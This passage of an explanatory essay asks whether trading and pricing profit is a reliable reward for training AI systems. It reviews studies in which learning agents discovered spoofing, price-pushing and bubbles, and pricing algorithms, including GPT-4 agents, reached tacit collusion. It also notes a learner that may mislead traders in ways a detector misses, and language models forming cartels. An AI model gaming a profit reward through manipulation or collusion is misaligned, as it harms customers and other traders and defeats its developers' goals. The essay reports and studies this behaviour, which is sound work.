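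Jane Street denied manipulation and called the trades basic index arbitrage. It said the options implied a higher value for the index than the shares did, so it bought the shares and sold the index through options, which brought the two prices closer together. The firm deposited the money, which let it resume trading, and appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in September 2025. The claims in SEBI's interim order are allegations, made before the firm had a full hearing.

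The defence is worth taking seriously, because an honest arbitrageur also buys in one market, sells in another and profits when the prices meet. SEBI replies that the two sides of an arbitrage should be roughly equal in size, and these were not. But the day's profit is the same under either explanation, so if a developer had trained a system on that profit, training would have reinforced the trades whether they corrected the index or distorted it.

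### What learning systems have done in artificial markets

People designed the strategies in all five cases. The convictions and settlements show that traders can make real profits by creating false prices, but not that a learning system would find such a strategy by itself. The evidence on that comes from artificial markets, which vary widely in how much they left the learner to discover.

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained a "manipulator" whose reward was its risk-adjusted return plus a bonus for the amount it traded. It traded against recorded hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Its orders had no effect on those prices, so the study can't show whether an agent would learn to manipulate a market. It does show how a bonus for trading more changes a strategy.

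In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) also built the manipulative tactic into their model. Their trader moves around a small grid of squares, each representing a portfolio, and tries to reach the most valuable one. A blocked square represents a contract that is hard to buy because too few people are selling. The trader can make honest moves or spoofing moves, which shift the blockage elsewhere. Most moves lose 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 1. From one square, spoofing reaches the goal in two moves and honest trading takes four, so spoofing is the best choice. When the researchers raised the penalty for spoofing to as much as 4.53 points, to represent a fine, only honest moves remained optimal. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective, since spoofing was still among the best moves in several squares even when it worked only one time in ten.

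The computer had the rules of this grid and calculated the best moves from them, so it didn't have to learn that spoofing works. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also say they chose the layout because manipulation might not have been optimal in others. The experiment reasonably illustrates why fines deter spoofing, but it doesn't show whether a system that had to learn how to trade would come up with spoofing.

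### Byrd's spoofing learner

Byrd's simulated market contained 1,000 slower traders, who acted on private valuations of a stock, and ten fast traders, who predicted prices from the order book. The learner's reward was its realised profit in dollars, less a small charge for each message it sent to the exchange. It could buy immediately, place an order to buy slightly below the market price, refresh that order, cancel it, sell its shares, or do nothing. These actions amount to spoofing only in combination, when a trader who already owns shares places a large order to buy more, waits for others to raise their bids, sells to them and cancels the order.

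The learner found that sequence within ten simulated days of training. Byrd measured it with a detector, a neural network trained to recognise the actions of a hand-written spoofer. The detector scores any sequence between 0 and 1. The table gives average daily results.

| Experimental trader | Its profit | Detector score | Result per order-book trader (fastest excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rule | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
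| Learner that cannot cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner whose reward the detector reduces | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learner whose choices the detector reweights | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The learner found the spoofing strategy from profit alone, which the grid experiment can't show. Nobody rewarded it for deceiving anyone or told it which sequence of actions to use. But the setup left it less to discover. Byrd had already confirmed, with the hand-written spoofer, that spoofing was profitable in this market, and he had chosen the size of the learner's waiting orders. With only six actions, the learner also had few sequences to try.

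The learner's profit also understates how much money the false prices moved between traders. Byrd's averages, multiplied by the number of traders, imply that the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day. The spoofer collected less than one percent of that, and nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 slower traders, whom the order-book traders would otherwise have exploited.

Byrd presents the last two rows as learners that stayed profitable without learning to spoof. I would be more cautious about that description if the detector score were the only evidence, because these learners earned about 50 times as much as the one that couldn't cancel orders, and the order-book traders lost nearly 50 times as much to them. This may be because the learners still misled those traders in ways the detector didn't recognise. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can only inhibit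 behaviour the detector recognises.

The main risk to a spoofer is that someone accepts its fake orders, and Byrd suspects this caused the unrestricted learner's rare but catastrophic losses. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024) modeled a learning market maker and found that the more willing it was to risk being left with unwanted stock, the more often it learned to spoof.

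### Learners that buy first and sell later

Other experiments involve real purchases instead of fake orders. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' study, the learner started with no information about price impact. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy steadily for 20 steps and sell everything at step 21, much like the nine purchases and one sale described earlier.

The set-up explains much of this apparent discovery. The rules required the learner to finish with no shares, so it had to sell at the end. The reward at each step was the price times the quantity bought, minus a trading cost. That formula rewards the learner for buying, although buying costs a trader money. When the researchers reversed the sign of the price-times-quantity term, the learner sold during the first 20 steps instead. In both versions, the learner traded in the direction the reward favoured, then had to reverse those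 trades at the end. That pattern happens to be profitable when one large order moves the price less than many small ones.

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) comes closer to showing a trading system discover manipulation on its own. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most profitable candidates, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats. Each candidate was a list of 800 decisions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Its score was its profit in a simulated market with 900 other traders, who based their expectations on the share's underlying value, its recent trend and random noise. The search went through 1,500 generations of 10,000 candidates, or 15 million simulated markets.

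The winning list bought heavily at the start, mostly waited while traders who followed the trend pushed the price up, and then sold its shares at the higher prices. The algorithm had not been given this or any other strategy. Mizuta did give it traders who were easy to exploit, since the largest weight a trader could put on the trend was 100 times the largest weight on underlying value. Every simulation also used the same random numbers, so the list only had to work against one particular set of traders, and Mizuta ran the full search only once.

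Mizuta then repeated the search with prices that didn't react to the algorithm's orders, as in a backtest. The winning list tended to buy because the price was below the underlying value, and it didn't manipulate the market. This raises a problem for the claim that real-world rewards resist gaming. Live trading removes the false profits that come from fitting a rule to old prices, but it also makes it possible to manipulate the price, which can't happen with recorded prices.

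Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology ran the most recent experiments. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market in which a few well-informed speculators trade with trend-chasing investors and with arbitrageurs who have limited ability to correct prices. The speculators are learning algorithms that seek trading profits, and they have a planning component that predicts how a trade today will change the situations they face later.

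According to Goldstein (2026) in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, speculators using planning algorithms learned to buy together when the asset's underlying value rose, pushing the price above that value. They then sold as the price fell back to it, at the expense of trend-chasing investors. Simpler algorithms that only reacted to past results behaved differently. Dou reports that the planning algorithms converged on creating and exploiting bubbles when trend-chasing was strong.

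They did this without communicating, which is surprising because each speculator has good reasons to defect. Once a bubble is large, each has an incentive to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others have few ways to punish a defector. There are similar questions about whether pricing algorithms collude.

Of these studies, the Wharton one gives the best evidence that learners can find a complicated manipulation on their own, because the speculators had to learn both the timing and the coordination. However, the researchers supplied the trend-chasers and the planning component, and had already worked out in theory that such bubbles could be sustained.

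Goldstein argues that the results should carry over to real markets, because AI agents, unlike human subjects, don't know whether they are in a laboratory. The doubt is about the other traders, because a real market has many more kinds of them than the simulation, and investors who keep losing money by chasing trends may stop.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Shearer and colleagues in which an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. In the simulation, the agent had outside holdings whose value depended on the benchmark, so it could afford to trade at a loss to move it.

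### How likely is this in a live market?

None of these learners traded with real money. Even if every result is correct, a system might not discover manipulation in a live market, where prices are noisy, trading costs money, other traders adapt and regulators watch for abuse.

Noise is an obstacle to making money this way. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested their learner at several levels of volatility, the highest based on Microsoft's shares in 2018. At that level, the learner's average profit over 1,000 tests was statistically indistinguishable from zero, as were the profits of two strategies calculated with full knowledge of how the market worked. The learner made a small but statistically significant profit only when volatility was less than a fifth as high.

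Noise matters less to a system that trades often. Based on the average and spread of profits that Tsaknaki and colleagues report, the learner would need about 6,000 round trips at the higher volatility before its profit stood out clearly from the noise. That would take more than 20 years for a fund that made one round trip a day, but Coscia's programs went through tens of thousands of cycles in about ten weeks.

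Trading costs and limited funds rule out manipulation for many systems. The language models that traded $10,000 each in the contests described earlier could not have moved the price of a large US technology stock by any useful amount. The same policy might move the price if it had a thousand times the money or traded a thinly traded stock. Fees are a weak defence against spoofing, because most exchanges charge mainly for trades and a spoofer plans to cancel the large orders before they trade. Aldridge and colleagues suggest that trading venues consider fees that rise with the share of orders a trader cancels.

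Competition should help as well, since traders who lose money to fake orders have a reason to stop trusting the order book. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites work by Wang and Wellman, who found that a spoofer could adapt to evade better and better detectors but became less effective as it did so. But JPMorgan's traders kept spoofing for about eight years in some of the busiest markets in the world, so any adapting by other traders in that time was not enough to make them stop.

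Surveillance catches spoofers, but often too late to affect training. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang write that spoofing is very hard to detect among the vast number of changes to an order book, although authorities have successfully prosecuted many traders. Police arrested Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash, and JPMorgan paid in 2020 for orders dating back to 2008. If a developer updates a policy every night on the day's profit, a fine five years later comes after more than a thousand updates in favour of spoofing. The fines in Martínez-Miranda and colleagues' grid worked because they came with the move itself. An exchange or compliance team that blocks the orders the same day would have a similar effect.

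A strategy is also harder to find when the learner has to take several steps before it earns anything. A spoofer has to place a large order, wait, trade on the other side and cancel, and half of those steps earn nothing. Byrd's learner chose among six actions, but a real trading system can choose any price, quantity and time, so random trial would rarely produce the whole sequence.

Moving a price to benefit another position is much easier to learn. In the formula λQ(N − Q), profit rises from the first share bought. A system that holds a large contract on the closing price will earn slightly more, on average, whenever it happens to buy a few shares before the close, and training can increase these purchases step by step. I think the sceptic is probably right about spoofing by a small system in a busy market, but probably wrong about a large system that trades both shares and the derivatives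 whose payouts depend on them.

A language model might not need to discover either strategy by trial and error. Court judgments and finance textbooks explain both in detail, and a model trained on them only has to try one to learn that it is profitable.

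## Can pricing algorithms raise their profits together without agreeing to?

The speculators in Goldstein's experiments inflated a price together without exchanging a message, and ordinary sellers can do something similar more simply. Two rival shops can both earn more by charging above the competitive price, as long as neither undercuts the other. Economists call such prices supracompetitive. Sellers who agree to charge them form a cartel. If there is no agreement and each seller keeps its price high only because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut, the practice is called tacit collusion.

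An auditor would find nothing wrong with the resulting profits, because the money really came from customers. Earning them still counts as gaming if the developer's goal was a system that makes goods people want and sells them efficiently. Retaliating against a rival's discounts raises the reward without serving that goal, and neither seller's reward includes the customers' losses.

### The gain from charging more together

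Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market that many later experiments have reused. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

This is called logit demand. The 2 represents the quality of the products, and the 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy neither. The 0.25 measures how different the products seem to customers. If it were smaller, more customers would switch products for a small saving.

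Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, gives the two benchmark prices for this market. At the competitive price, $1.47, neither firm can earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, is about $1.93. The formula implies these profits for every 1,000 potential customers:

| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
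|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $223 | $223 |
| Both charge $1.93 | $337 | $337 |
| Firm 1 charges $1.66, firm 2 charges $1.93 | $412 | $201 |

A firm that cuts its price from $1.93 to $1.66 earns 22 percent more, at its rival's expense. If each firm keeps responding to the other's latest price with whatever price earns it the most that day, both end up at $1.47.

Customers gain more from this rivalry than the firms lose. Raising both prices from $1.47 to $1.93 adds $229 to the firms' combined profit but costs the 1,000 customers $388, counting the extra they pay and the purchases they give up.

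### What two simple learners did

Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a Q-learning program, a simple kind of reinforcement learner that keeps a table of estimates. The program could charge 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and it remembered only the last price that each firm had charged. There were therefore 225 possible situations (15 × 15) and 3,375 cells in the table (225 × 15). Each cell estimated the long-run profit from charging one price in one situation. In every period, each program did the following:

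1. It looked up the row for the two latest prices.
2. It charged the price with the highest estimate in that row or, some of the time, a random price.
3. It received the period's profit, and the two new prices became the next situation.
4. It updated the cell it had just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation).

In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15, so each new experience counted for 15 percent of the revised estimate. The discount factor δ, which sets the weight the program gives next period's profit relative to this period's, was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random less often over time, but after half a million periods each still chose about one price in seven that way. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

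To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues defined the profit gain

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. It is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Over 1,000 sessions, it averaged 0.85, which in the table's terms is about $320 per firm instead of $223. Changing the learning and exploration rates left it between 0.7 and 0.9. With three firms it fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56.

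High prices don't prove collusion, because two programs that had learned badly might also charge too much. So the researchers repeated the training with programs that couldn't retaliate because they had no memory of past prices. They also trained programs that retaliation could hardly deter because they put little weight on future profits. The profit gain was small in both cases. With the weight on future profits (δ) at 0.35, the gain was 16 percent, and rounding prices to the 15 permitted values could account for up to 12 of those 16 percentage points.

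The most informative test was a forced price cut. Once a pair of programs had settled on prices, the researchers made one charge less for a single period, then let both follow what they had learned. The other program cut its price in the next period. In sessions that had settled at $1.78, it cut by about 13 percent, to roughly $1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then rose back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and on average it lowered the first program's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent.

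After one program was forced to cut its price slightly, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them. A price war explains this better than a drift back to the system's resting point. Even the program that had been forced to cut lowered its price again as soon as it regained control, although its rival's last price was still high.

Trial and error can produce this behaviour because each estimate includes the value of the situation that follows. A program that tries an undercut collects the extra profit, then faces a rival that charges less, and so lowers its estimate for undercutting. In about half the sessions, neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy while the other kept its own. Across all sessions, a program lost on average only 0.2 percent of its profit by not playing the best reply to its rival.

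### Is the learning too slow to matter?

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and a period has to last long enough for customers to react to a new price. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, notes that German petrol stations change prices about once an hour. At that pace, a million periods would take 114 years.

Calvano and colleagues replied that the programs began to raise their profits long before they settled, and that a firm could do most of the training in simulation. To test how much of that training would carry over, they separated trained pairs and matched each program with one it had not trained with. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, so most of what a program had learned applied only to the program it had trained with. The gain then recovered to slightly below its original level in less than a tenth of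 the original training time.

Frick tried a faster learner, soft actor-critic. Q-learning updates one table cell at a time, so a result at $1.50 doesn't update its estimate for $1.51. Soft actor-critic uses neural networks, so one result also changes its estimates for nearby prices. It can charge any price within a range instead of choosing from a list, and it explores less when the best price is already clear.

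Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each, or just under six years of hourly prices. The average profit gain was about 30 percent, and individual runs ranged from 10 to 60 percent. Frick then forced each seller in turn to cut its price for one period. In 36 percent of these tests, the rival's response made the cut unprofitable. Prices usually returned gradually after a one-period punishment. In one run that Frick examined closely, however, a large cut led both sellers to settle near the competitive price.

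The speed objection is weaker than it was, but these numbers are easy to misread. Two sellers choosing prices completely at random would have had a profit gain of about 40 percent, so we can infer little about strategy from an average of 30 percent. The 36 percent is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure was already 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were close to competitive. At the competitive price, no price cut is profitable, with or without retaliation. Only the runs with both high prices and effective punishments count, and they were a minority. When a cut was profitable, however, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent, which a firm could easily overlook in a real market.

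Frick also mentions a learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, that needed only about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. Developers also use algorithms from this family to fine-tune language models. The pricing algorithm's profit gain exceeded 80 percent, but it charged high prices unconditionally, without punishing price cuts. An economist wouldn't call that collusion, because a rival could undercut the seller without being punished, but customers would still overpay until a rival did so.

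A 2024 study by Epivent and Lambin raised another doubt about the early results. It found that Q-learning programs punish price rises as well as price cuts, which would be an odd policy for a business. Banerjee's sellers, which used neural networks, instead cut their prices after a rival's cut and raised them after a rival's rise. Their average price was $1.65, about 12 percent above the competitive level.

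The set-up made this pattern easier to find. The sellers received a summary of their rival's recent price movements, and their six possible actions included matching the rival's price, undercutting it and following it upwards. But Banerjee also found good evidence that retaliation was holding prices up. In a second version of the market, some buyers committed in advance to any seller that made a deep enough cut, so a seller that undercut its rival kept some of its sales during the price war that followed. Sellers trained in that market charged only 6 percent above the competitive price. When Banerjee forced a seller to cut its price, retaliation cost it less there than in the original market, and a cut that had lost money in the original market became profitable.

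### Language models that set prices

The speed objection is weak for language models because their training text already includes accounts of price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into a market with the same kind of logit demand. In each of 300 periods, each agent read the recent history of prices, sales and profits, wrote notes for later periods and set a price. The researchers told each agent to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with the other seller.

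The agents' prices rose above the competitive level within those 300 periods, which is less than two weeks if prices are set hourly. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. One version told the agent not to take actions that would undermine profitability, and another reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but higher with the first. The agents' written plans suggest that one reason was concern about starting a price war, which made them less likely to cut prices.

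Nobody had trained these agents on the market's profits, so the experiment shows only where such training might start. A Q-learning program has to discover by accident that both firms can charge more, but a language model can start at a high price, and training would reinforce that choice if profits were the reward. Language models running simulated vending businesses have even formed cartels.

### High prices without any strategy

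Some high prices come from a flaw in how the programs learn. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied programs that couldn't observe a competitor. The programs were bandit algorithms, which choose between actions by tracking the average reward of each. Two of them repeatedly played a game in which each could charge a high or a low price. As in the table above, both earned more when both charged the high price, but each could gain by undercutting the other.

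Suppose two copies of the same program start together and neither ever acts at random. They receive identical rewards, so they always make the same choice. With the table's numbers, each earns $337 when both charge $1.93 and $223 when both charge $1.47, so both programs keep the higher price. Neither collects the larger profit from undercutting, because the other always changes its price at the same time.

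Douglas and colleagues proved that two identical pricing programs from a broad class without randomness always end up charging the high price. If both keep making some random choices forever, they end up competing, because each sometimes charges the low price while its rival charges the high one. If the randomness fades over time, either outcome is possible, depending on chance. A little randomness in breaking ties may not be enough to prevent the high price.

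This matters for interpreting the earlier results, since the randomness in Calvano and colleagues' programs also faded, but it doesn't fully account for them. Programs that merely moved in step would not be expected to start a price war after a forced cut, and the versions without memory should have kept their high prices.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes raised a related objection. They gave their programs enough economics to work out, after each period, what every other price would have earned. Frick reports that prices then typically fell to the competitive level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the slower programs in that comparison explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. Both sides may be right about their own programs, in which case whether collusion arises in practice depends on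 which kind firms use, and firms rarely publish that information.

Economists and courts care a great deal whether high prices come from threats or from poor exploration, but the distinction matters less for deciding whether profit is a reliable reward, because customers pay too much either way. The cause does affect how long the high prices last. Prices that depend on poor exploration should fall when a better learner enters the market and undercuts them, whereas effective threats would deter that learner too.

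### Do the sellers have to be identical?

In most of these simulations, the sellers were copies of one program that began training on the same day, whereas real competitors buy different software at different times. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) gave Q-learning sellers different settings and found that the sellers rarely all earned profits above the competitive level. That outcome returned when the researchers used slightly more complex agents that learned to predict their rivals' behaviour.

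This suggests that differences between sellers mainly hinder simple programs. Grondin and colleagues also describe earlier work by Rocher and colleagues, in which one seller exploited regularities in its competitors' pricing algorithms to steer the market to higher prices. The competitors had no reason to object, because every seller's profit rose.

Differences in firms' costs reduce the profit gain less than differences in their algorithms. When Calvano and colleagues gave one firm half the other's production costs, the gain fell only from 85 to 76 percent. It fell further, to below 60 percent, when firms entered and left the market at random, which also made some price cuts profitable.

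What happens when the algorithms train at different times is still mostly unknown. The rematched Q-learning pairs give some evidence, but both algorithms in each pair had already learned to keep prices high with another algorithm. Frick lists the harder case, a trained seller facing one that learns from scratch, for future research.

Exploration is another unresolved cost. A pricing program has to charge many bad prices before it learns to cooperate, and if it trains in a live market, the company loses real profit. In a two-player game that Grondin and colleagues used as an illustration, an agent that settled early on a worse outcome earned about 17 percent more over a million rounds than one that slowly found the best outcome. A company that chooses software by its accumulated profit might therefore prefer a program that never learns to collude.

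### Trading algorithms that hold back

Traders can collude by trading less. Suppose several speculators know that a share is worth more than its price. Each wants to buy, but every purchase raises the price for all of them. If they all bought small amounts, the price would stay low and the group would earn more. But as in the pricing game, each could gain at the others' expense by buying more.

Before their work on bubbles, Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied this situation in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their simulated speculators used Q-learning and traded alongside investors who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to the share's value. The speculators learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition. The researchers found two separate reasons for this.

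One mechanism is a threat of punishment. Speculators can't see each other's orders, but they can see the price. If it moves further than it would if they were all holding back, they trade aggressively for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable. This works only if the price reveals cheating. When unrelated trading is heavy, or when prices already reflect information efficiently, a single speculator's extra orders can't be detected from the price, so the threat fails.

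The other reason is that the speculators share a learning error: they rarely correct an underestimate of what bold trading earns. In an invented example, bold trading earns $10 a day on average but varies widely, while cautious trading earns a steady $6. After a bad week of bold trading, a program may lower its estimate of bold trading to $4. It then switches to cautious trading and rarely collects the data that would correct the mistake. If it has a good week instead, it raises the estimate to $16, keeps trading boldly and soon learns that $16 was too high.

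If all the speculators make this mistake, each one's caution keeps prices favourable for the others. This requires neither threats nor a readable price, so it can persist even in an efficient market. Contrary to the usual hope, noise can promote coordination as well as prevent it, because it makes threats ineffective but also produces the bad weeks that cause the mistake.

Sceptics argue that real markets have too many traders for this to matter. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (Pastushkov, 2024) summarises a 2022 study by Cartea and colleagues in which prices seemed to exceed competitive levels only when all traders used the same algorithm and started on the same date. With five or more competitors, prices became competitive. Cartea and colleagues concluded that regulators had little to worry about.

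Pastushkov's own simulation weakens the objection about numbers, because uncompetitive prices still arose frequently with 100 traders. Each trader decided how much of their wealth to invest and whether to pay for information about an asset's next payoff. But all 100 used versions of the same bandit algorithm, upper confidence bound. Douglas and colleagues give that family as a standard example of programs without randomness, the kind that gets locked into high prices. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether a large population of traders using different algorithms would also produce uncompetitive prices.

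In *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025) describe overpricing that depends directly on the choice of reward. Their model has two learners, one representing dealers and the other the traders who deal with them. Each tries to increase its cash plus the value of its shares at the current market price. Both hold shares, so a higher price raises both rewards. The researchers proved that common learning methods lead the pair to push prices persistently above the share's fundamental value.

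In this case the reward is weaker evidence than cash profit, because much of the gain is unrealized. The model also excludes short selling, or betting that the price will fall. In a real market, short sellers would have a reason to push an inflated price back down.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which are required to publish their prices, so companies can watch their competitors continuously, much as the simulated sellers do. Pricing software that learns from its results became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how the software affected margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs.

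The researchers had no record of which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to the price of crude oil and to the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017.

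A manager might buy pricing software because a new rival has opened across the road, and the rival would affect margins too, so comparing adopters with other stations wouldn't isolate the software's effect. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Brand headquarters may have helped pay for the software, and its decision shouldn't depend on conditions at one station. Using this method, the researchers estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent.

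That figure alone could just mean that the software predicts demand well. Grondin and colleagues criticize such studies for this reason, since a firm may start to predict demand better at the same time as it starts to learn from its rivals. Assad and colleagues have a good answer. Better predictions should also help a station with no local competitor, but they found that margins rose only at stations that had one. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

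The size of that last effect is less certain. Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, put it at almost 40 percent compared with markets where nobody adopted. A Marketing Science Institute announcement for a talk by Ershov gives 30 percent (MSI, 2024). Either would be a large increase in a business with thin margins.

The stations' behaviour also resembled the simulations. Once every station in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, each was more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, while its response to price rises didn't change. According to Frick, margins grew gradually over a couple of years, which is much faster than Q-learning from scratch with hourly pricing and somewhat faster than Frick's own learner.

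The inferred adoption dates are the weakest part of the study. If the method had mislabelled stations at random, the true effect would probably be larger than the estimate. But the errors may not be random, because the method treats quick responses to rivals as a sign of adoption. A brand that told its managers to match every local price cut might be mislabelled as an adopter, and such matching can discourage price cuts even without learning software. Using the brand's adoption to predict each station's wouldn't solve this, because the instruction to match prices would also come from headquarters.

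Swedish data from 2021 to 2023, for which researchers knew the algorithm each station used, point the other way. Simpler programs with fixed rules were common, and only a handful of stations used AI. The AI stations' margins were on average somewhat lower than before, though their prices were relatively high during the afternoon peak. With so few AI stations, the data can't show what happens when every competitor in a market uses a learning program, the situation in which the German study found its effect.

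The German data also can't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same product. If they did, the supplier could have coordinated their prices using data from all of its customers, and the programs wouldn't have needed to learn collusion independently. Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities take a census of the software stations use, which would help tell the two explanations apart.

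## Can real profit come from luck or hidden risk?

A fund with no skill can earn real money without deceiving other traders or overcharging customers. It may have been lucky, or it may have accepted a small chance of a very large loss (tail risk) that hasn't happened yet. Investors have struggled with this for decades, because they too have to use past profits to decide whom to reward.

### Selling insurance against a crash

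*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) calculates how a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, would have performed at actual market prices from 1992 to 1999.

| | The fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return over eight years | 2,721% | 367% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

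The fund did nothing but sell put options on the S&P 500. The buyer of a put option pays a premium for the right to sell at a fixed price, which works like insurance against a fall. The fund's puts had a fixed price about 7 percent below the index's level at the time of sale, and they expired within three months. If the index was above the fixed price when an option expired, the fund owed nothing and kept the premium.

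The fund made its first trade in December 1991, when it had $10 million of capital and the index was at 387. It sold 2,300 contracts, each covering 100 units of the index at a fixed price of 360, and collected about $1.1 million. If the index had ended 20 percent lower, a drop that happened in a single day in October 1987, the fund would have owed about $11.6 million, more than it had.

Nothing that bad happened in those eight years. The closest was August and September 1998, when the index fell 14 percent and the fund lost almost a third of its value. The next two months were the fund's best, and it finished 1998 up 87 percent. Under a reward based on annual profit, 1998 would have ranked as its second-best year.

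The real funds run by LJM, an American investment manager, also sold options but were less lucky. According to the SEC's complaint, they lost more than $1 billion, over 80 percent of their value, in two trading days when market volatility jumped in February 2018. The SEC (2025) announced that LJM and two of its managers had consented to final judgments over allegations that they misled investors about the risks.

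Selling insurance isn't wrong in itself. Lo points out that catastrophe reinsurers take this kind of risk knowingly and hold capital against it. But the premiums look like skill to anyone who sees only the returns, and it takes a very long record of returns to measure the risk. Lo calculates that an investor would need 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years of data to estimate a 5 percent annual chance of disaster with a standard error of one percentage point.

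Inspecting the trades may not help either. Lo describes a second fund that never sells an option. It buys more of a share when the price falls and sells some when the price rises, in amounts that reproduce the payoff of selling a put option. Its position reports look like those of a contrarian investor. Forbidding a trading policy to sell options therefore doesn't remove the risk, since the policy could end up with the same exposure by learning that buying after a fall is usually profitable.

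### Faking skill with a fair bet

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, showed that a manager with no skill can imitate any record of steady excess returns. Suppose the manager has w dollars and wants to beat a benchmark, such as government bonds, by a fraction a. The manager does the following:

1. Pick an event, such as a large rise in the stock market, that has probability a/(1 + a).
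2. Sell bets that each pay $1 if the event happens. The fair price of each bet is a/(1 + a) dollars.
3. Sell (1 + a)w of these bets, which brings in aw dollars. The fund now holds (1 + a)w, exactly enough to pay every bet.
4. Put all the money in the benchmark and wait.

If the event doesn't happen, the fund beats the benchmark by a. If it does, the fund pays out everything except any interest it has earned. The fund survives with probability 1 − a/(1 + a) = 1/(1 + a), so its expected value is (1 + a)w × 1/(1 + a) = w, which means the manager has added nothing on average.

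With a = 10 percent, the fund has a 91 percent chance of surviving one year and a 62 percent chance of surviving five (1/1.1⁵). A manager who fakes 3 percent a year has a 74 percent chance of lasting ten years. Measuring returns daily doesn't expose the trick any sooner, because the manager can make smaller bets each day with the same overall chance of surviving the year.

In one of Foster and Young's examples, a manager starts with $100 million and charges a common hedge-fund fee, 2 percent of the fund each year plus 20 percent of returns above the benchmark. The manager can expect to earn more than $19 million over five years.

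### Why bonuses can't screen out the unskilled

If a contract never makes managers pay for bad results, an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one and collect the same fee with probability 1/x, where x is the total excess growth factor being imitated. For excess growth of 3 percent a year over ten years, the unskilled manager's expected fee is at least 74 percent of the skilled manager's. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund barely helps, because a fair bet costs them nothing on average.

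The obvious remedy is a penalty, such as a $1 million deposit that each manager loses if the fund crashes. An unskilled manager who fakes 10 percent a year for five years would then have a 62 percent chance of collecting the fee and a 38 percent chance of losing the deposit. The manager still comes out ahead on average if the fee is above 0.38/0.62 × $1 million, or about $610,000.

A skilled manager never crashes but could otherwise invest the $1 million privately. At the same excess return, it would grow by 1.1⁵ − 1, or 61 percent, so the skilled manager also wants a fee above $610,000. In general, with a penalty of δ, both managers need a fee above δ(x − 1), so any penalty that keeps out the unskilled manager also keeps out the skilled one.

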